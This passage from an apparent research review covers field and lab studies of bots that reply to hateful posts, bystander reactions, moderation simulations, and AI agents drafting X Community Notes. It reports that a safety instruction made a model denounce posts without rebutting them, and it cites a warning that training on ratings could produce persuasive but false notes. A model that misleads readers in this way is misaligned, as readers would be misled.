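Engagement was lower after a bot reply in three of the four sets of tweets analysed, but the drop was statistically significant only in the set containing all original tweets. Among original tweets with at least a hundred new views, the drop shrank to 8 percent and was no longer significant. The significant result therefore depends on including tweets with fewer than a hundred new views. Among hateful tweets that were themselves replies, engagement rose slightly in one set and fell in the other. At the average rates, a tweet with 50 views would have received 1.3 likes after a bot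 reply instead of 1.7.

Engagement is also weak evidence about the author, because the likes come from other people, and a tweet can lose likes while its author keeps posting similar ones. Podolak and colleagues did not report whether authors deleted their tweets or what they posted next. They did find that original tweets with at least ten new views received about two and a half times as many replies per view as those in the control group, not counting the bot's own replies. They suspect that many of these came from the tweets' authors or from people already following the discussion, in which case the bot may have started many arguments. A later section covers how such exchanges affect readers.

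Reviewers rejected 406 of the bot's 1,282 draft replies, 238 of them because the original tweet wasn't hateful. Without this review, nearly one in five of the bot's replies would have scolded someone whose tweet wasn't hateful, even though the classifier had scored 100 percent precision on its test data. Reddit's moderators also face this gap between test results and live use.

Most of the other rejections were for poor drafts. Tweets in the control group had no drafts, so they couldn't be rejected for this reason, and the two groups may not have been quite comparable by the end. GPT-4 cost about five cents per reply, so the reviewers' time was probably the main expense.

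The bot enforced what was essentially the researchers' own norm. They started from a Council of Europe definition of hate speech and tried to leave alone tweets that only criticised the cost or direction of aid. They concede that this line is subjective and that living in a city with many refugees may have affected where they drew it.

### Fixed text against model-written text

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tracked people who had posted hate on X. They found these people in June and July 2024, checked each post by hand, and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. One group got no reply. Each person in the other four groups got one reply, which either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, and was either fixed text or written by a model for that particular post. The final sample was 2,664 people.

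The team chose each fixed reply at random from five versions of the message. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the tailored replies. The team instructed it to write two or three short, respectful sentences that addressed the content of the post. The empathy replies also had to explain why the post was harmful. People ran the accounts that posted the replies, giving each account a unisex English name and a history of harmless posts about things like sunsets. The team did not tell the people who received the replies that a model had written some of the text.

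Two weeks later the team checked three things:

- whether the author had deleted the original post;
- how many hateful posts the author had made since, which a classifier counted in up to 100 of their latest posts;
- how the average toxicity of the author's posts had changed, as scored by Google's Perspective API, a tool that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion.

These were the averages:

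| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed text, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Fixed text, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Model-written, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Model-written, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between users, such as the age of their accounts and how much hate they had posted before. Four comparisons were statistically significant. Among these, users who got a fixed warning made 1.03 fewer hateful posts (about 11 percent) than those who got no reply (p=0.022), and users who got empathetic replies written by a model were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the original post than those who got no reply (p=0.0345).

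The other two differences were between model-written and fixed text. Model-written warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than fixed ones (p=0.032), and toxicity rose by 2.80 points more after model-written empathetic replies than after fixed ones (p=0.048). Without adjustment, the toxicity gap was 6.75 points, so its size depends heavily on the adjustment.

The experiment's strengths are that it measured what people did, it had a larger sample than the earlier experiments, and Bär and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which left them less room to pick the analysis with the most favorable result. They conclude that model-written counterspeech is ineffective and may even backfire.

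### How good is the evidence that it backfires?

A reply backfires if the person who receives it behaves worse than they would have with no reply. By that standard, the model-written warnings did not backfire. People who received them made 9.16 hateful posts, compared with 9.07 for those who received no reply. The model-written warnings did worse only in comparison with the fixed warnings, which seem to have helped. The toxicity result is also weak evidence of backfire, because no kind of reply changed toxicity significantly compared with no reply.

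Users who got model-written empathy messages deleted their hateful posts less often than users who got no reply. Fixed empathy messages had almost the same effect, lowering deletion by 2.62 points (p=0.055). If something backfired, it was probably the appeal to empathy, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The team made 18 comparisons. Twelve compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, and six compared model-written with fixed text for each strategy. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0028. The smallest p-value was 0.022, so none of the four results remains significant after the correction.

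The effects may still be real. Bonferroni is a strict correction, particularly when comparisons overlap, and four results fell below 0.05 when we would expect one by chance. But overlap also means that a single fluke can affect several results. The group that got fixed warnings appears in two of the four. If that group happened to contain calmer people than the adjustment could account for, that accident would explain both the favorable result for fixed warnings and the unfavorable one for the model's warnings. The difference between the two kinds of warning also stopped being significant (p=0.107) in another analysis that allowed paying subscribers to react differently from other users.

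The hopeful result needs the same caution, because the two experiments disagree. In 2021, empathy seemed to help and warnings did nothing, but in 2024 warnings seemed to help and empathy, if anything, did harm. The results differed even though Bär and colleagues had modelled their fixed messages on the earlier ones. They suggest that the platform had become more hostile in between and that people had less to fear from posting hate.

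Consistent with that explanation, subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes, reacted worse than other users to empathetic replies, and worst when a model had written them. But this finding came from a further round of comparisons, and the control groups do not clearly support the idea that users have become more shameless. Among users who received no reply, 7.13 percent deleted their post within two weeks in 2024, compared with 5.1 percent within four weeks in the winter of 2021–22. The two teams selected posts differently, so this comparison is rough.

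Llama 3 is also a 2024 model, and much more capable models are now available. Bär and colleagues tried GPT-4 as well and saw no real difference in the replies, but it is also old now. Because the accounts looked human, the experiment can't show how people who post hate would react to a bot that identifies itself, so operators who want to deploy a labelled agent need other evidence. The later section on disclosure and consent discusses whether researchers should run undisclosed accounts at all.

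### When people rate the replies

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, July 2026) seems to contradict Bär and colleagues. The researchers had a model answer toxic comments from five political subreddits and asked almost 4,800 people to rate the replies. Some versions of the model saw only the toxic comment. Others also saw the messages before it, ten of the commenter's earlier posts, or both. A few had extra training on collections of counterspeech or on ordinary Reddit conversations.

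Two versions did somewhat better than the basic one on some measures. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply thought the version given both the conversation and the commenter's history wrote more suitable replies and was more likely to persuade the commenter. Among raters who also saw the context, only the version given the conversation without the history scored significantly higher for persuading the commenter. The four versions with extra training did worse on almost every measure. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that reading people's old posts to persuade them also raises concerns about profiling.

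The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and both could easily be right, because "generic" means something different in each. Bär and colleagues use it for a fixed message that ignores the post. Cima and colleagues use it for a reply that a model writes to the post without any further context, which is roughly what Bär and colleagues call contextualised. The 2024 experiment compared fixed text with a model's replies, while the 2026 one compared a model's replies with those the same model wrote when given more information.

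They also measured different things. The raters were paid crowdworkers who guessed whether a reply would persuade somebody else. None of them had just been publicly rebuked for posting something hateful, and their ratings agreed poorly with one another. Cima and colleagues stress that they measured perceived persuasiveness and that people who actually post hate might react quite differently, and they cite the 2024 experiment as a reason for caution.

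In the 2024 experiment, fixed warnings were the only replies associated with significantly fewer hateful posts than no reply. Raters judging how well a reply suited the comment would probably have scored these warnings poorly, because the wording didn't depend on what the author wrote. A team that chose its messages by those ratings might have rejected the warnings first.

### Why a reply might provoke its author

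Bär and colleagues suspect that some recipients recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, or disliked receiving sympathy from software. Other research has found that people spot tailored model text more easily than generic text, but nobody asked the recipients, so this explanation is a guess. Ratings collected by Cima and colleagues don't support it either. Raters preferred the replies they found more artificial to the ones that sounded human. Many of the human-sounding replies read like ordinary Reddit comments and never asked the recipient to behave differently. This was true of nine in ten replies from the version with the most extra training and context. However, the raters were judging replies sent to other people, and they may react differently when a machine rebukes them directly.

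Who sends a reply could matter more than how it is worded. Munger's message worked when it appeared to come from a white man with an audience, whereas the accounts in the 2024 experiment deliberately revealed no gender, ethnicity or beliefs. An AI agent that discloses that it is an AI can't pass for a member of the poster's own group. It might still have authority in a forum if it speaks for moderators who can remove the poster. The removal explanations that Jhaver and colleagues studied came from somebody with power over the post, and they seemed to help even when a bot sent them. A stranger who sends a warning on X has no such power and can rely only on the poster's concern about who else might be reading.

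A tailored reply may also give the author more to argue with. A paragraph on why a post is harmful is easier to rebut than a reminder that friends and family can see it. Podolak and colleagues noticed something similar. When their bot answered an original tweet with a link to a source, other users replied 24 percent more than when it didn't include one, and the tweet got just as many likes. The bot added links only where it had a relevant article, though, so the subject of the tweet might explain the difference.

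In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to find 5,723 hateful Reddit comments that had received counterspeech from other users, then checked whether each comment's author returned to the argument. In 47 percent of cases the author returned without further hate, in 20 percent returned with more, and in 33 percent stayed away. Authors were more likely to return when the counterspeech addressed them as "you" or used negative emotional language. When they did return, hate was more common after aggressive counterspeech and less common after respectful counterspeech.

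These are only correlations, since people who are already somewhat willing to talk may attract more respectful answers. The sample also leaves out exchanges that ended with the counterspeech. The figures still suggest that a hateful answer to counterspeech is far from inevitable.

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) describes University of Southern California research on subreddits devoted to hate that complicates the advice to be polite. Counterspeech did little to reduce people's engagement with those communities unless it was hostile. This needn't contradict Song and colleagues, since an insult could make somebody angrier in the thread and also less keen to come back to the forum. Operators would find the result hard to apply, since they are unlikely to want an agent that insults people.

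*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a study of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, suggests a type of reply that is easier to deploy. The least hate followed when people stated their opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. Sarcasm could help too, especially where organised extremists were active. The researchers again observed replies rather than assigning them at random.

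Any reply gives a post attention, which may make the person who wrote it more inclined to leave it up. This could help explain why empathetic replies lowered deletions in 2024. An experiment could test this by sending some people a neutral reply unrelated to hate. The control groups in 2021 and 2024 got no reply, so those experiments can't separate the effect of what a reply says from the effect of getting one. Gennaro and colleagues considered a neutral message but decided against it because they feared it would make the hateful tweets more visible.

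### Whether safety training weakens the argument

Another suspicion is that models make poor counterspeakers because their developers have trained them to be careful. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) asked a small model, Mistral 7B, to answer posts from a white supremacist forum. In half the set-ups, they also gave it a standard safety instruction to be caring and respectful and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. Seventeen volunteers rated the replies.

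The replies scored 3.04 for the strength of their arguments with the safety instruction and 3.38 without it, on a scale from one to five (p=0.017). An automatic check found the two sets about equally safe. The instruction tended to make the model denounce posts instead of answering them. In an example from the paper, a post called black people uncivilised. With the instruction, the model called the statement harmful and urged everybody to work for a fairer society. Without it, the model replied that no scientific evidence supports the claim and explained where civilisation comes from.

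However, the experiment tested an instruction, not training. Bonaldi and colleagues chose this model because, as far as they knew, it had received no safety training, so they could turn the caution on and off. From a preliminary look at other models, they suspect that training has a similar effect and is harder to undo, but they did not measure this. They do not recommend removing the safeguards.

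An operator may be able to recover much of the lost force by changing the prompt. When Bonaldi and colleagues asked only for a reply, the cautious model scored 2.78 and the other model 3.53. When they told each model to attack the stereotype behind the post, the cautious model scored 3.27 and the other 3.48. A model given a specific claim to rebut seems less likely to make general appeals to fairness.

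It is much less clear that people who post hate would respond to the stronger argument. The fixed warnings that were associated with fewer hateful posts in 2024 contained no argument against the poster's views. Even the crowdworkers in the 2026 study seemed to favor replies that sounded like a moderator's intervention over replies that engaged closely with the post. Better arguments might still matter to other people in the thread, who have less invested in the original post.

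## Bots that openly speak up in a thread: effects on the people who watch

A hateful post may have hundreds of readers, so a reply can be worth posting even if it only influences bystanders. A bot that says it is a bot may influence them as effectively as a person could. Evidence about readers is scarcer than evidence about authors, and it comes mostly from surveys, laboratory studies and simulations. Hardly any studies track what real bystanders do after a bot replies publicly.

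### What readers learn from a reply

People judge what a group accepts partly by what its members object to. If nobody objects to ten hateful comments, readers may conclude that most members tolerate hate, even if most dislike it. People who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer. Researchers call this the spiral of silence, and a single public objection might interrupt it.

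But people are also less willing to step in when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. A reader who sees that a bot has already answered may feel no need to respond. A bot's reply could therefore encourage some readers to join in and discourage others.

*Tackling Hate Speech Online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025) reports an experiment on how counterspeech from an ordinary user affects bystanders. The 246 participants, all adults in the UK, saw a Twitter thread containing a racist reply about Chinese people. One group saw nothing further. The other four groups each saw a different response from another user, who tried to educate the racist, called on others to intervene, changed the subject or insulted the racist. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to take each of eight actions, such as reporting the tweet, comforting its target or ignoring the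 thread.

Most of the predicted effects did not appear. The exception was changing the subject, which raised the average for ignoring the thread from 3.62 in the group that saw no counterspeech to 4.16 (p=0.007). The group that saw somebody educate the racist averaged 4.10. Jia and Schumann had not predicted that increase and reported no separate test of it, but their published averages imply a p-value of about 0.02 before any correction. The increase could mean that readers relax once somebody has dealt with the problem. The group that saw a call for help averaged 3.45, slightly below the group that saw no counterspeech.

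It isn't always bad for onlookers to leave the response to someone else, because a calm reply might discourage them from joining a pile-on as well as from posting a helpful comment. Participants rated their likelihood of posting something offensive at the racist at 2.06 without counterspeech and 1.48 after an attempt to educate the racist, though differences between the groups on this question were not significant after correction.

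These are small differences in what people said they would do, and the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects. Jia and Schumann also cite studies of real conversations in which counterspeech tended to attract more counterspeech. But those studies can't measure how many readers saw a reply and decided to say nothing.

### Civilbot

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines bystanders' reactions to a bot. The researchers recruited through the Chinese messaging app WeChat, selecting people who used social media often and cared about issues such as gender and race, but usually stayed silent when they saw hate. They analysed results from 52 participants, aged 18 to 27 and mostly undergraduates.

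Each participant chose eight questions on a mock-up of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Under each question, they read a few neutral answers and then a hateful one, and rated how confident they felt about countering it and how willing they were to take part. Civilbot then replied, tagged as the platform's own bot. Participants could like the reply or write their own comment. They then repeated the ratings and judged the reply. The session ended with an interview.

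GPT-5 had written the replies in advance, following eight strategies that combined three choices:

- **Form:** a question or a statement.
- **Tone:** friendly, or sharp and sarcastic.
- **Appeal:** to reason, by giving facts or exposing errors, or to emotion, by condemning the speaker or supporting the target.

Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. On a five-point scale, they gave Civilbot 3.33 for credibility, 3.31 for overall agreement and 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Many found its arguments formulaic or irrelevant. They rated appeals to reason higher than appeals to emotion, though the difference was clear only when the tone was friendly and was not significant when the tone was harsh.

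Emotional replies worked less well partly because a bot had sent them. One participant thought it meaningless for a machine to say it stood with somebody. Some also felt uneasy about a machine attacking a human, although participants often wrote harsh replies themselves. A strategy that works for a human counterspeaker may therefore fail for a labelled bot.

Participants' confidence and willingness to take part rose only slightly after they read Civilbot's replies. Tone had no significant effect in the overall test (p=0.198), and neither did form or appeal, although Wang and colleagues suggest that tone influences the size of the rise. The experiment had no condition without a reply, so some of the rise could have come from asking people the same questions twice.

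The interviews revealed more. Participants described four reactions, which depended on how good they thought the reply was and whether it drew them in:

| Civilbot's reply | The bystander steps in | The bystander holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Good | **Guidance:** the reply offers an argument to build on | **Substitution:** the reply has done the job |
| Poor | **Reverse motivation:** somebody has to correct it | **Negative modelling:** if the bot can't do it, the task must be hard |

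After reading Civilbot's reply to a post calling Koreans stingy and arrogant, one participant thought of examples to use in their own reply. Others were afraid of a quarrel and preferred to like Civilbot's comment, hoping it would get far more likes than the hateful post. When the bot replied badly, one participant reasoned that an AI knew more about the subject than they did, so they had little hope of doing better. Another couldn't resist correcting a reply that had missed the point. Wang and colleagues think that confident people tend to correct a bad reply, while less confident people withdraw.

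It is hard to judge a bot by how many people join in after it speaks, because people might comment just to correct a clumsy bot, or stay silent because they are satisfied with a good one. Harsh, emotional statements were among the worst-rated replies in the study, yet they scored relatively well on willingness to take part.

The study doesn't establish how common each reaction is. It also took place in a laboratory with a researcher present, and one participant said the lack of privacy had kept them from commenting. Strangers on a real site might behave differently, especially after seeing the same bot many times.

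### Awards from a bot on Reddit

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bot's influence spreads in a real forum, though their bot praised people instead of correcting them. Between April 2025 and January 2026, their software gave awards (badges that appear below a post or comment) to relatively inexperienced Reddit users in 12 subreddits on subjects such as books and personal finance. The software gave about half of the awards from an account that announced itself as a bot, and the rest from one that looked human.

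Each award came with a private message that either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that their post had won a lottery. Other users could see the badge but not the message or the sender. Including a control group that got no award, the study had nine groups and 2,442 observations.

The awards did not make people more active. Recipients of the bot's lottery award made fewer contributions over the next 12 hours than the control group (p=0.027) and wrote fewer words (p=0.009). Recipients were also less likely to reply privately to the bot than to the account that looked human.

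Oda and colleagues tested whether the effects spread by measuring the votes and replies that other users gave to recipients' later contributions. The bot's awards did not increase votes or replies. Moral praise from the apparently human account was followed by more votes (p=0.048), but this result is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The lottery result needs similar caution. Comparing eight kinds of award with no award on two measures of activity takes 16 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.003. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected figures. A random award from a bot may put people off, but this result is weak evidence for that.

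The experiment is even less informative about public enforcement, because the bot never spoke in a thread. Oda and colleagues considered having GPT-4 post a public comment with each award, which would have let them study observers. They dropped the idea because the drafts were generic and repetitive and they worried about annoying the community. Newer models can probably write better comments. Researchers could test the effect directly by posting a labelled bot's reply in randomly chosen threads and comparing how other members behave there and in the remaining threads. Matias tested posted rules in much the same way.

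### Bots that ask and remind

In conversational moderation, a moderator talks with someone whose comments are causing trouble and tries to steer them towards a better discussion. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether language models could do this. Paid workers played the author of a controversial Reddit comment and exchanged three messages each with a moderator bot. The workers rated the GPT-4 bots as reasonably specific and fair, but less successful at making them respectful or cooperative. The best bot used Socratic questions, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy that prompts people to examine their own beliefs.

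Other workers then read the finished conversations. They largely agreed with the role-players about how fair and specific the GPT-4 bots had been, but thought the bots had done significantly less to make the offender respectful and cooperative. Cho and colleagues conclude that people can feel more influence than their words reveal. The role-players may also have rated the bots generously. In either case, readers see an offender who has barely changed.

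In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven subreddits to invite people whose toxic comments had been removed to talk privately with a chatbot, and 893 took part. Depending on the participant's group, the bot told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged reflection. About a fifth of participants engaged in some self-reflection, and about a fifth of the conversations included some hostility. With some approaches, reflection rose as high as 38 percent or hostility fell as low as 11 percent.

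Over the following month, however, the participants' toxicity did not change significantly compared with a control group who had agreed to take part but had no conversation. Only 12 percent of the people invited had responded, and participants who had been more hostile before were less likely to have a good conversation, so the bot may have done best with people who were already unlikely to cause much trouble. The conversations were also private, which may make it easier for somebody to admit fault but prevents the rest of the subreddit from learning a norm from them.

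In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which a bot addressed a whole group. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot posted an argument that nobody had raised, introduced by "Have you considered". The bot was meant to broaden the discussion, so the experiments provide evidence about how people respond to public prompts from a bot, but only indirect evidence about enforcement.

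In the second experiment, groups raised an average of 15.4 distinct arguments without the bot, 17.4 when it appeared as "Moderator", and 16.6 when it appeared as "AI Moderator". Since the bot introduced up to three arguments, people may mostly have been adopting its suggestions. The difference between the two labels wasn't significant, though the experiment can't rule out that disclosure reduces a bot's influence. The bot had no significant effect in this experiment when it appeared as an ordinary participant, with or without an AI label.

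The bot did not make participation more even. In the second experiment, people in every group with a bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute than people in groups without one, and they tended to rate the discussion as less representative. Even useful, polite interruptions can apparently make people feel crowded out. This may not be a general problem, though, because people in the first experiment did not report a significant loss of opportunity.

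### What simulated users can and cannot show

A simulation can run the same thread with and without moderation, which is impossible in a real forum. In *Evaluating Online Moderation via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) created 30 characters, each with a personality and opinions, and had a language model act them out. The characters wrote freely in one version, while in the other, a character who wrote something toxic received a moderation message and remembered it when writing later posts.

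Across five runs, a standard message changed total toxicity by between −6 and +5 percent. Messages tailored to the character, with the tone left to the model, reduced it by up to 11 percent, though they made no difference in one run. Banning characters at their second offence cut toxicity by 45 to 58 percent, but it also removed an average of 45 percent of all posts and comments, many of them harmless.

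The simulation also shows how moderation could affect people who never saw the message. In one thread, a moderated character replied more mildly, and another character, who had received no message, then answered more mildly too. Better behaviour could plausibly spread this way, but Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that humans still need to assess whether the simulated reactions to moderation are realistic.

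Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation of Online Moderation Strategies via Synthetic Simulations*, compared a model moderator under five sets of instructions with no moderator. A language model rated the moderated discussions less toxic. But the moderators stepped in at almost every opportunity, and the simulated users tolerated it. Tsirmpas and colleagues note that needless interventions tend to irritate real people and may make them more toxic. A forum that relied on the simulated users' reactions could therefore end up with a bot that irritates its members. A threshold for stepping in, like the one Bruns describes for the Passau bot, could help prevent this.

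Both simulations also leave out the choice that matters most for bystanders, whether to speak at all. Fidone and colleagues made every character post or comment at each step to save computing time, while Tsirmpas and colleagues used a formula to pick the next speaker. No character could choose to stay silent because the bot had already said enough, or leave because it posted too much. Simulations like these are useful for finding faults in a bot, such as a habit of interrupting, before it is used with real people, but they can't establish whether it will bring silent readers into a discussion.

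### When an open bot should speak

Participants in the Civilbot study wanted the bot to answer only some hateful posts. Several thought that replying to extreme abuse was pointless and that the platform should remove it, partly because a reply could draw more attention to it. When a post was only mildly offensive, a correction could feel like an attack on somebody who had meant little harm. Participants saw the most value in replies to posts already getting a lot of attention, where many readers might otherwise take silence for agreement.

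When a bot speaks, it seems to help most by giving readers something they can use, such as a fact or an argument, in a friendly tone. The awards on Reddit gave people nothing to use in a discussion, and they had little effect. The clearest risks come from replies that are shallow, misread the post or arrive too often. A bot that discloses it is a bot doesn't seem to ruin a useful contribution by doing so, but its claims of sympathy or solidarity become harder to believe.

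In the recovery forum, for instance, a bot could publicly tell the newcomer that his advice breaks a norm. Everyone reading would learn the norm, but they would also see it scold someone for being kind, under a post by a woman who has just relapsed. The bot could instead mention that members usually answer from their own experience, and ask whether anyone has been through something similar. That would state the norm while leaving the most important part of the reply to the members. No experiment has tested whether they would then reply.

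## X: agents that draft Community Notes, and a chatbot asked to settle arguments

X has two ways to enforce a norm against spreading false or misleading claims. In Community Notes, humans and AI agents propose corrections, and a correction appears under a post only if human volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Anyone who doubts a post can also tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, in a reply. Grok answers publicly within about a minute, and nobody has to approve the answer first. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, runs both X and Grok.

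### How a note gets shown

X started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note about a post, usually citing a source, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what everybody sees. X instead uses a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that appeal to people who have disagreed about earlier notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

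r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- **r̂ᵤₙ** is the rating the algorithm predicts that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful.
- **μ** is a general average, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's leniency.
- **iₙ** is the note's own quality, or helpfulness score.
- **fᵤ · fₙ** is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

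The algorithm infers each rater's position from their past ratings, without any data on their politics, and the resulting scale runs roughly from left to right. A note appears when its helpfulness score, iₙ, reaches 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

Suppose a post claims that murders in a city doubled last year. One note calls this another lie from people who hate the city. A second note says police recorded 212 murders, up from 198, and links to the figures. The same 100 people, 90 of them left-leaning, rate both notes. For simplicity, suppose all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), the general average is 0.3, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones.

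| | Partisan note | Cross-partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from 90 left-leaning raters | 90 | 72 |
| Helpful ratings from 10 right-leaning raters | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 80 |
| Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's quality (iₙ) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one, which matches how they voted. For the other note, it gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for every rater. The partisan note stays hidden even though more people liked it.

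If only the 90 left-leaning people had rated the partisan note, their votes could be explained equally well by the note being excellent or by it just suiting left-leaning readers. The algorithm favours the second explanation because it penalises large quality and leniency terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026). In this example, it would attribute five sixths of the note's appeal to viewpoint and give the note a quality score of about 0.12.

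The raters therefore enforce what people on both sides find helpful, which is a narrower standard than accuracy. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, audited X's scoring code and found that only notes calling a post misleading can appear. Among posts that users had asked Grok to verify, they found 2,981 notes vouching for the posts. Raters called these notes helpful more often than notes criticising the posts (60.6 percent of ratings against 50.0 percent), but X displayed none of them. X has said that it plans to let such notes appear eventually. Until then, the system cannot help readers who wrongly doubt a true post.

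There is good evidence that displayed notes slow the spread of misleading posts. X's researchers cite one study that found 46 percent fewer reposts after a note appeared, and another that found the odds of an author deleting the post roughly doubled. These results look better than those for public corrections by individuals, which led some Twitter users to share lower-quality news afterwards. But the figures for notes cover only the post that received the note, not what its author posted next.

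### Letting agents write the notes

In June 2025, Li and colleagues, who included several X employees, proposed that language models and people should both write notes, but only people should rate them. They argued that trust in the system depends on who evaluates the notes rather than who drafts them. Models could respond to misleading posts sooner and cover obscure claims that volunteers don't address. People would still be better at handling breaking news and specialist topics, and at judging how readers will interpret a post.

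They also proposed training models on the ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A second model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, combine the predictions into an expected quality score, and reward the writing model for drafts that scored well. They warned that this could produce bland notes, or persuasive but false ones.

X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, the company's own account of the system, describe how it works:

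1. A developer registers an account, and X supplies it with posts that users have flagged. A request for a note counts as a flag, and so can a reply asking Grok whether a post is true.
2. The agent writes 50 test notes. Software checks that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive, and that they address the post's claims without adding opinion.
3. An agent that passes can submit notes for rating. Raters see a label identifying them as AI-generated.
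4. X adjusts the agent's daily quota according to its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful.

The daily quota falls sharply with an agent's hit rate, from 500 notes at 20 percent to 50 at 10 percent. Human writers average only about 1.4 percent, a rate that would limit an established agent to about five notes a day.

### Are the agents' notes any good?

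The most careful test is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), in which the researchers ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A version of Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note and drafted it. GPT-5-mini declined to write notes on 29 percent of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and on another 7 percent for lack of evidence. The researchers compared the 1,614 notes the AI writer published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

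In the full sample, 13.07 percent of the model's notes and 18.02 percent of the human notes earned the helpful status that makes a note visible. Raters judged 1.12 percent of the model's notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13 percent of the human notes. The model could therefore appear to write more cautiously than people do.

Li and Bakker argue that these figures are confounded. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while humans could write at any time. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the model's. Earlier notes get more exposure, so the human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and the model's only 22. The algorithm's penalty pulls every quality score towards zero, and a note with few ratings has too little data to overcome it. That could make both verdicts rarer for the model's notes, regardless of their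 quality. Raters may also have learned something from one note before judging another.

The main comparison therefore uses individual ratings instead of each note's final status. It draws on 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people and allows for differences between raters and between notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored the model's notes 0.104 higher than human notes.

Li and Bakker conclude that the model's notes did better across the political spectrum. This is true of the averages, but when raters were sorted into three groups, the advantage was about 0.10 in the centre and on the left and only 0.01 on the right. The main statistical model implies that strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes. This matters because a note needs support from both sides to appear. The choice of sources might partly explain the difference, since the model's notes cited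 outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes far more often than the human notes did, but the study didn't test this.

A further comparison used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. The model's notes again scored higher, with an average quality of 0.21 against 0.18. They also reached the threshold more often, at 2.40 percent against 1.89 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

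Raters can also tag the reasons for their ratings. They tagged the model's notes as well sourced more often than human notes, and as argumentative less often. But in 36.6 percent of critical ratings of the model's notes, raters said the note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes. The model often treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. It was worse at judging whether anyone had taken a statement seriously than at checking whether the statement was true.

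R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of 24 AI accounts, seems to contradict the raw figures. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0 percent of AI notes became visible, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. But R Street counted human notes on every kind of post, including many that hardly anyone rated, while Li and Bakker looked only at posts where their own agent had written a note. Much of the gap R Street found could therefore come from which posts the agents answered.

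### Do eight bots write half of all notes?

In May 2026 the news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3 percent of visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of that month. Their share of all notes written is smaller, because most notes never become visible and AI notes become visible more often than human ones. Some people have since wrongly repeated the figure as half of all notes.

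The report's main point holds up, however, and the concentration may be greater than it suggests. Indicator described the bots' operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but Miller and colleagues disclose that X runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, through several accounts. From June 2 to 29, it wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of visible notes, and its notes received 55 percent of the views that visible notes received. Some of the eight accounts in May may therefore have had the same operator, possibly X.

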